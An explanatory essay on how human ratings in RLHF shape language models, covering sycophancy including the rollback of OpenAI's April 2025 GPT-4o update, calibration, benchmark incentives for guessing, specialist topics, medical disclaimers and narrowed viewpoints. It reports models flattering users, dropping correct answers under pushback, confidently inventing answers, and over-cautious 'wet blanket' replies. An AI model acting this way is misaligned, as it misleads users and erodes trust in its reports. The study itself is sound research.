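In the example at β = 0.5, λ is about 0.86, which brings agreement back to 50%. The researchers prove that, among all the models that agree no more often than before training, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result. They did not train a model this way. A developer would need to know which prompts contain a false belief and have a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to detect when the user only implies the belief. The chat model might also learn to exploit the detector's errors. The penalty only stops training from adding sycophancy, so a model that agreed half the time before training still does afterward.

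### Users' ratings compared with paid ratings

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but it suggests an important difference between paid raters and users, who rate answers to their own prompts.

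A paid rater typically judges an answer to a stranger's question. The rater has no plan or reputation to defend, and the company can tell them to mark down flattery, as OpenAI does in Project Lily. A user who presses the thumbs-up button judges an answer to their own question, with no guidelines to follow. Users know some things better than any rater, such as what they meant and whether the code ran, but they are poor judges of answers about whether their business idea is good or who was to blame for a quarrel.

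Stanford researchers published an experiment with 2,405 people in *Science* in March 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, people who had talked once with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. If these users gave the model a thumbs-up, the rating would reflect their trust but not the damage to their relationships.

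### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. The company said it had wanted to improve the model's default personality but had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal,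 "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The added signal therefore came from users, not paid raters. The primary signal had been counteracting sycophancy, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of that signal came from paid raters.

Changing only the weights of the reward signals can make a model favor flattering answers. Suppose that the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and that users' ratings score it 1.5 points above. The candid answer leads by 0.5 if the primary signal has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.25 if the two signals have equal weight. For a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, ideal training at β = 0.1 would produce the flattering answer less than 1% of the time with the 80% weighting and 92% of the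 time with equal weights.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but the trial was very unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured it. Its expert testers did not name sycophancy as a problem either, though some said the model "felt" slightly off and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

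By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- let problems of behaviour block a launch, even when the numbers look good
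- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first
- revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

### Sycophancy before any ratings

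*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. Another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third covers personal advice, for example whether the model validates the user or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

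| Test | Model | Base model | After demonstrations | After comparisons | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
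| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on comparisons increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On personal advice, nearly all of the increase came before this training. Olmo 3's biggest increase on opinions came during its last training stage, which used verifiable rewards.

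These results don't rule out an influence from raters. Other companies' models wrote many of the demonstrations, and those models had also been through preference training, so raters' tastes may have entered through the examples. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the comparison data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones by an internal measure. But the results are evidence against the idea that a developer can fix the problem by correcting the comparisons alone.

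Base models scored high on the first test, but earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic at all. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions and directly read the probability each version assigned to each option.

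The first behaviour is deference to a claim in the prompt. When the prompt included "I think the answer is B", every base model gave B a higher probability, and the increase was larger for a professor's claim than for one from a stranger known to be unreliable. Much of the increase came from mentioning B at all, since a sentence that only named B as one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. Post-training barely changed which sources had more influence, but it made models more confident in their own answers. A more confident model changes its answer less often, even if the user's claim influences it just as much.

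The second behaviour, giving way in conversation, came from post-training. In Yao and colleagues' test, base models mostly kept a correct answer after a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released chat models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In Tülu 3, the version trained only on demonstrations gave way most often, and training on comparisons reduced the behaviour. In OLMo 2, every stage increased it. Base models gave way more often in Yang and colleagues' test than in Yao and colleagues', probably because the user in Yang's test went on to offer arguments and citations.

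### Newer models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though it had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. The phrase suggests that a model that has learned to avoid flattery may discourage people needlessly.

Results from independent tests depend heavily on how hard the user pushes. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a study that University College London carried out for UNESCO and presented in November 2026. The models answered simple questions about climate science correctly about 90% of the time, but accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing the answers. All 15 models eventually accepted a false claim. About eight in ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection.

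Researchers in Würzburg asked only one question per test. They wrote 192 prompts in which a person describes their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks for approval. According to БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, the chatbots objected nine times out of ten, and their mistakes were mostly on milder cases, such as white lies to a partner. The models were at least a year old, but the article adds that Google's newest Gemini still misses the company's own target for a balanced model. The Stanford researchers found much more agreement in everyday disputes. They used about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Lee reports that the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

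## Does rating make answers more precise, or only more confident?

In May 2025, the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a full title, a university and a year, but every title and year was wrong (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Nobody had pushed the models towards these answers, so sycophancy can't explain them.

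The answers were precise but false, and they expressed no doubt. An answer can also be true but vague, or stated with far more confidence than the model's track record justifies. Ratings affect truth, precision and confidence differently, so a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the others.

### Truthfulness before and after RLHF

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) studied how ordinary preference data affects truthfulness. They trained four small base models: Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The data was about 100,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. The researchers then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. They tested every version on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA in multiple-choice form, with four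 or five options and one correct answer.

Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the models and both methods. The figure seems to be relative, since the paper describes a fall in the error rate from 56.8% to about 39% on a test of moral judgement as a 31% improvement. If so, a model that chose the right answer 40% of the time before training would choose it 30% of the time afterwards. Most of the loss came when the models imitated the preferred answers, before PPO or DPO began. Some of the Pythia base models failed to repeat any of the options in 2% to 8% of cases, but that would have lowered their scores before training, so it can't explain the decline.

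The data is a more likely cause. A language model wrote the answers, and raters only chose the better one in each pair. Li and colleagues point to a pair of answers about the best-selling candy in the United States, neither of which names a candy. A model that imitates either answer learns a style but no facts about candy.

This seems to contradict the InstructGPT result, in which RLHF roughly halved the rate of made-up content, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which credits post-training with better factuality scores. But the InstructGPT gain came on tasks where the prompt contained the source text, so a rater could check a summary against it. TruthfulQA's questions are about the world, so a rater has to know the answer or look it up. OpenAI also used its own data and much larger models than Li and colleagues did. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but GPT-4's gain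 is a reason to think that size or data matters.

Kalai and colleagues add that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which base models pick up from the web and many raters would recognise as false. But TruthfulQA tests for this kind of error, so the kind of question can't fully explain the drop in Li and colleagues' models. The most plausible reading is that ratings make a model more truthful when raters can check the claims and are told to, and that general-purpose preferences alone are not enough.

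### Calibration

When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence.

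The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over all levels of confidence, weighting each gap by the number of answers at that level. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 of its answers a 95% probability and gets 60 of them right, which is 75%, so the gap is 20 points. It gives the other 20 answers a 60% probability and gets 12 right, so the gap is zero. The calibration error is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0, or 16 points.

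Kalai and colleagues reprint GPT-4's calibration charts from before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed, which suggests training affected its confidence more than its knowledge.

Pretraining encourages calibration. If a base model systematically assigned too much probability to its most likely continuations, lowering those probabilities would reduce its prediction loss, so training tends to correct the excess. Even a well-calibrated model can make false statements, though. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, according to Kalai and colleagues' theory.

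Reinforcement learning has no such correction, as the formula for ideal training shows. Suppose a calibrated base model gives option A a 70% probability and option B 30% on a set of questions, so A is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model relies on the same evidence and predicts that 70% of raters would prefer A. At β = 0.5, training raises the probability of A to 93%. A is still right on only 70% of these questions, so the calibration error rises from zero to 23 points. If the raters knew things the model didn't, accuracy would rise too and the gap would be smaller.

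Comparisons within one family of models fit this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared Mistral 7B with a version trained on demonstrations and a version also trained with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. DPO also had the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). The errors can be large. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on demonstrations and then with DPO had a calibration error of 25.2% on medical questions, and GPT-4o's was 21.2% in a separate test.

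Contrary to a common claim, post-training does not always make models overconfident. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3, an Alibaba model family, were better calibrated than the base versions across model sizes and for all three methods of estimating confidence. The comparison covers Qwen3's post-training as a whole, so preference training might have harmed calibration while another stage more than made up for it.

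After RLHF, a model's probabilities may partly reflect how much people disagree. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, tested three versions of GPT-3 on language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable. The RLHF version gave the most human-like answers, errors included, and its uncertainty closely followed the variation between people. That is close to what one would want for questions of usage, but it could make a model confidently wrong on a factual question that most people get wrong.

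### The penalty on doubt

Users of a chat model rarely see its probabilities, only words such as "I'm certain" or "perhaps". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, all in use in 2023. Unless asked to, the models expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of answers. When the researchers varied the instructions, mostly asking for such expressions, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The certain answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, while guessing would give 25%. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but even the answers that expressed certainty were wrong nearly half the time.

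GPT-3 and Llama 2 base models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and so did a GPT-3 version trained on demonstrations. The RLHF versions did the opposite. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". These were its average scores:

| Opening of the answer | Average reward |
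|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Expression of certainty | 0.82 |
| Expression of doubt | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between the plain and the doubtful openings predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Raters' actual preference was far weaker. In the datasets used to train this reward model, 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected texts expressed doubt. Raters didn't favour expressions of certainty either, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

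Even the raters' small preference against doubt could change how often a model expresses it. If few pairs have two answers that both express doubt, the figures imply that the doubtful answer won about 47% of the time. Ideal training at β = 0.1 would then cut a model's share of doubtful answers from 50% to 24%. With the reward model's much larger gap, doubtful answers would almost disappear.

Raters who cared only about accuracy would also reject more doubtful answers, because those answers were less often right in Zhou and colleagues' test. The dataset figures therefore don't prove that raters dislike doubt in itself. The capital-city test is better evidence of bias in the reward model, because the openings contained no answer that could be right or wrong. But a reward model trained on whole answers may score such fragments oddly.

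This matters because people treat plain statements as confident ones. In a trivia game with an imaginary assistant, Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on about 90% of both plain and explicitly certain answers, and looked up about 90% of those worded with doubt. In a 50-round version with feedback after each decision, the assistant expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants then made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds, although the assistant's stated confidence by then matched whether it was right. Those who had instead seen it express doubt about five right answers recovered to 98%. The difference suggests that false certainty harms later decisions more than needless doubt does, though each version had only 25 participants, all in the United States.

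Reward models show a similar bias when a model gives its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score of 0 to 3 to one copy of an answer and 7 to 10 to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the answer had lost its original comparison. In the same study, chat models trained with PPO or DPO mostly rated their own confidence near the top of the scale, while the versions trained only on demonstrations spread their ratings more widely.

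### Guessing against abstaining

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this behaviour on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random is right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it scores higher than a model that says "I don't know".

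Suppose two models each have the information to answer 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, gets six right and scores 76, with 24 false answers. A developer who chooses by score would pick the second model, even though it makes up answers.

The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score of a guess is

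p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. These are the expected scores for four levels of confidence:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

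(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how strongly benchmarks influence training. Such an influence is plausible because developers compare versions by their benchmark scores, and many verifiable rewards are also either one or zero.

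Human comparisons differ from these benchmarks because a rater can prefer an honest "I don't know" to an answer they know is false. That amounts to a penalty for errors, but only for the errors that raters catch. Suppose that an answer which looks right earns one point, an error the rater catches costs one point and abstaining earns nothing. If raters catch a share d of errors, the expected score of a guess is

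1 − 2d(1 − p)

When raters catch every error, a model gains by guessing only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When they catch 80%, the threshold falls to 37.5%. If they catch fewer than half, even a model that is certain to be wrong gains by guessing. For claims that raters can't check, human comparisons can reward made-up answers more than a benchmark does, because a benchmark gives wrong answers no points. When claims are easy to check, comparisons can discourage guessing more than a benchmark does.

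The result also depends on how raters judge answers that admit ignorance. InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin suggests that telling raters to reward humility can make a model too unsure of its answers. Its confidence then matches its accuracy no better than an overconfident model's does.

### Exactness

A guess scores highest when it looks like a full answer, so training can push a model that bluffs to be specific. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If a model is 90% sure of the season but only 5% sure of the day, the vague answer is far more likely to be true. But it gets no credit on a test that asks for the day, and a rater who can't check the date may find it evasive. Training on such test scores or ratings could therefore make answers more specific but less likely to be true.

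An answer can also be precise by stating conditions and exceptions, as when it adds that the usual dose of a drug is too high for people with kidney disease. The penalty on doubt may also apply to such qualifications, because they use many of the same words. "This drug may raise potassium levels" can state a risk exactly, but "may" is also a common hedge. A reward model that has learned to mark down hedging words could favour a flat statement that is wrong for some patients. This is a conjecture, since Zhou and colleagues tested expressions of uncertainty about capital cities, where no qualification was needed.

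*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that people don't favour jargon for its own sake. But the pairs of answers in that experiment varied only the wording, so they don't show whether raters would choose a simple answer that is slightly wrong over a technical one with the right conditions. Testing that would require pairs in which a domain expert had confirmed that the simplification changed the meaning, and raters with and without the relevant knowledge.

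A model sometimes has to work through a problem to give an exact answer. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better ratings for tone or format would not correct this kind of error, but an automatic check could directly reward the right count.

### Training a model to match confidence to accuracy

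When a developer knows the right answers, a suitable scoring rule can teach a model to state confidence that matches how often it is right. For example, a model might state a confidence c and receive a penalty of (1 − c)² if it is right and c² if it is wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when c is 0.7. Claiming certainty raises the average to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. The loss used in pretraining is also proper, but preference comparisons don't offer the same guarantee.

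Leng and colleagues tried to get a similar effect without known answers. One of their methods retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that raters preferred and low confidence on those they rejected. This assumes that rejected answers are wrong. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the rater rejected the single word "Paris", so this method would teach the reward model to favour low confidence in a correct answer.

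The other method changes the reward during training:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence rating, the average is a running one, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores one point below, the same confidence subtracts 0.8. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, with the steps written out:

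| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence | Chance that a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 54.8% | 43.7% | 98.5% | 51% |
| Ordinary RLHF (PPO) | 73.9% | 25.7% | 99.6% | 52% |
| RLHF with the changed reward | 76.4% | 15.5% | 91.8% | 56% |

Adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives the model's implied confidence, provided the model was overconfident at every confidence level. By this estimate, ordinary RLHF made the model slightly more confident but better calibrated, because its accuracy rose much more than its confidence. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their figures for this model show a lower calibration error after PPO in nine of twelve tests. For their Mistral model, the error rose slightly in most tests.

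The last column of the table is less encouraging. A value of 50% means that the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. The changed reward brought the average rating closer to the actual share of right answers, mostly by lowering it, but a user still couldn't tell from the rating which answers to check. Ratings can therefore have a low calibration error and still be almost useless for any single question.

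Another approach corrects the chat model's probabilities afterwards, without changing the model itself. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* did this with small base models as a reference and no labelled answers. It cut calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o and from 25.2% to 5.4% for the Llama model. Post-training had evidently not destroyed the information needed for a good estimate. But the correction applies to probabilities, so it doesn't by itself change the answers users read.

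Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests instead. Each question would include the penalty for a wrong answer and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 90% confident. Developers could then check whether at least nine in ten of its answers were right, and repeat the test at other thresholds. Such an instruction may achieve little if wrong answers aren't penalized in training. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

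## What happens to specialist topics that few raters know?

InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. If one request in 10,000 is about lichens, roughly three of those prompts would have been too, and the raters who got them may have known nothing about the subject. The finished model still answers questions about lichens, in the style that raters preferred on other subjects. The same is probably true of many specialist topics.

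### How ratings reach a subject that nobody rated

Developers first choose the prompts whose answers people will rate. If they sample customers' requests, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's prompts, each subject appears about as often as customers ask about it, so a small field hardly appears at all. Developers can add specialist prompts, but if the raters don't know the field, as reportedly happened with Google's Gemini, the extra ratings are poorly informed. Errors peculiar to a small field will therefore probably survive training, because nobody marked them down.

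When the reward model scores answers on a subject missing from its training data, it can only apply what it learned from other subjects. If raters liked complete, tidy, confident answers to common questions, it will probably score a standard overview above an answer about a disputed detail. It may also favour the majority view, which sounds familiar and needs fewer qualifications. However, under the formula for ideal training, two views that earn the same reward keep their relative shares of the model's answers, so a minority view shrinks only if its content or usual wording earns a lower score.

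A written policy can affect a model's answers in a field even if no answers from that field were rated. A company that worries about harm or liability can write one rule for all medical or legal questions, which its raters or judging models then apply. In these fields, the model will probably give a disclaimer, a refusal or a referral to a professional where it could have answered fully. Topics that don't raise these worries, such as lichens, should be unaffected.

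### An illustration: what is a lichen made of?

This example uses invented numbers. The textbook answer is that a lichen is a fungus living with an alga or with bacteria that photosynthesise. Lichenologists have disagreed about whether the yeasts found in the outer layer of some lichens are a third partner or only occasional residents. A base model could draw on many web pages that give the textbook answer and on a few papers and news articles about the yeasts.

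Suppose that the base model gives the textbook answer 80% of the time and mentions the yeasts in the other 20%. Lay raters can't tell which answer is more up to date, and 60% of them prefer the simpler textbook answer. At β = 0.1, ideal training cuts the share of answers that mention the yeasts to 0.4%. Adding a few specialists hardly helps. If specialists make one comparison in 20, and 80% of them prefer the answer with the yeasts, raters still prefer the textbook answer in 58% of all comparisons, and the yeasts appear in only 1% of the trained model's answers.

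A specialist would find nothing false in the textbook answer but would notice that it leaves out the dispute and the evidence on each side. A student who had never heard of the dispute couldn't notice the omission. The result would be the same even if nobody had rated any questions about lichens, as long as the reward model had learned an equally strong preference for simple answers from other biology questions.

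### Do preferences carry over to other subjects?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, on people's preferences in one domain and tested them in another. They used three pairs of domains:

- summaries of Reddit posts, then summaries of news articles
- answers from a Reddit forum for engineers, then answers to cooking questions
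- requests about cybercrime, then requests about violence and physical harm

They compared training on demonstrations alone with DPO, PPO and three newer methods. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, ORPO combines demonstrations and comparisons in one stage, and GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. For the first two pairs, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose between the model's answer and one written by a person. These are Llama's win rates on summaries:

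| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Reddit demonstrations | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Reddit demonstrations and comparisons (DPO) | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| News demonstrations and comparisons made with a larger model (DPO) | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The researchers emphasise the 32-point gap between Reddit and news in the third row of the table, and call methods such as DPO brittle. But adding the Reddit comparisons also raised the win rate by 30 points on Reddit posts and by 22 points on news articles, although nobody had rated a news summary. With GRPO the gap was only 4 points, mainly because the model did worse on Reddit posts, winning 62.6% of comparisons.

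For the last row, the researchers had no human ratings of news summaries, so they paired a larger model's summary with the original human one and labelled the larger model's as preferred. A tenth of this data worked almost as well as all of it. But the summaries became less varied, as a score for differences in meaning between summaries of the same text fell from 0.46 after Reddit demonstrations to 0.24 after Reddit comparisons, and to 0.07–0.08 when DPO, KTO or ORPO used the larger model's summaries. About one summary in ten then followed the larger model's template, which opens with "The article discusses", compared with one in 500 of those written by people. A developer without raters for a field can get better scores there by using another model's answers, but their model may also copy the other model's writing patterns.

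The engineering and cooking test is closer to the case of a specialist question. Training on engineers' demonstrations and comparisons barely changed the win rate on cooking questions, which was 61.4% for the base model and 61.5% for the trained model. But the researchers noticed that the trained models often answered cooking questions like engineers. When a user asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour it, the base model said that they flavour the gravy. The trained model said that they stop the bird from sticking and the fat from smoking or catching fire, and didn't mention the gravy.

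To measure this effect, Karouzos and colleagues used a second judge that penalised answers written in the wrong field's style. Models trained only on engineering data lost 3 to 4 points. But a model trained on cooking demonstrations also lost 3.5 points, so the second judge may simply have been stricter. The turkey answer shows that a model can drop a practitioner's point and still sound helpful, but not how often this happens.

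*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models directly, using 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote the scoring criteria, and the researchers kept a pair only if human checkers agreed with the automatic scores. Specially trained reward models picked the better answer in 63% to 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.7, a general chat model asked to act as judge, picked it in 87%.

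The researchers conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law, but their figures don't support a claim that strong. The best general models are probably much larger than the reward models, and the difference in accuracy largely disappears between models of similar size. Qwen3-8B, a chat model, chose correctly 75.7% of the time, while a reward model of the same size built on it reached 78.1%.

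Length appears to have affected the scores. The better answer was 3% longer on average in the pairs that test legal knowledge, but 48% longer in those that test legal analysis. The chat model Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.3% on both. Three reward models of the same size from the Llama 3.1 family scored between 60% and 68% on knowledge and between 68% and 76% on analysis. One would expect this pattern if the reward models had learned elsewhere that longer answers tend to win, although the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

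### Disclaimers and referrals

If company policy added caution to medical answers, disclaimers should be common. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements that the model is not a medical professional and that its answer doesn't replace professional advice.

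| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but disclaimer rates also fell steeply in the later years. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers. Disclaimers also didn't closely match the risk of a mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong detail can be dangerous.

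The researchers could not determine why disclaimers became less common. With medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, so developers may have thought disclaimers were less necessary. Changes in web text probably don't explain the drop. For mammograms, the disclaimer rate fell from 11.7% to zero between the May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI changed the model's later training.

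The prediction about disclaimers was wrong for these models, but the one about referrals remains untested because the researchers deliberately left out advice to see a doctor. A model could have stopped saying it wasn't a doctor and still told the user to see one instead of answering the question.

Caution also doesn't reliably spread from one field to another. In Karouzos and colleagues' third test, models trained on demonstrations about cybercrime gave safe responses to only 39% to 42% of violent requests. Olmo 3 did much better, at 76%, when trained with KTO without prior demonstrations. A company that wants caution in a particular field therefore has reason to cover that field explicitly.

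A model can also give a cautious answer without any disclaimer, by making only claims it can support and leaving the hard part open. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, scores how well a model supports its claims separately from how well it resolves the facts and legal issues. In US criminal law, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 out of 1 on the first measure but 0.32 on the second. This gap could reflect a learned preference for safe generalities or the difficulty of the cases for the model.

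### Which viewpoints survive

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine early models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. They scored how closely the probabilities a model gave to the possible replies matched the distribution of replies from 60 demographic groups, with 1 meaning an exact match.

The base models' answers came closest to those of moderate people with lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. But the models trained on feedback matched almost every group less well than the base models did. Between the base model davinci and the RLHF model DaVinci003, the match score fell from 0.77 to 0.66 for very conservative people and from 0.77 to 0.72 for liberals. The RLHF model usually gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer, such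 as approval of Joe Biden, while real liberals disagree among themselves.

The groups closest to OpenAI's models resembled InstructGPT's raters in some respects, such as education. The researchers warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated its commercial models. A model from AI21 Labs showed no such shift after training on human feedback.

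In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base and post-trained versions of eight open model families for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis, without giving them a list to choose from. They used 64 wordings and collected 50 answers to each. Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and alternative economic systems and social or political approaches less often. For the larger post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those of the smaller base models. The difference in the share of answers is smaller than that. For example, if a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to 92%.

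Part of the change may come from post-trained models following instructions better. Many of the prompts asked for one "concrete" solution in a sentence, and a base model that called for social transformation had arguably not given one. The ideas that remained weren't always conventional. On poverty and homelessness, post-trained models mentioned universal basic income more often and reform of landlords' powers less often. The narrowing there favoured a proposal that is much discussed but not necessarily the majority's choice.

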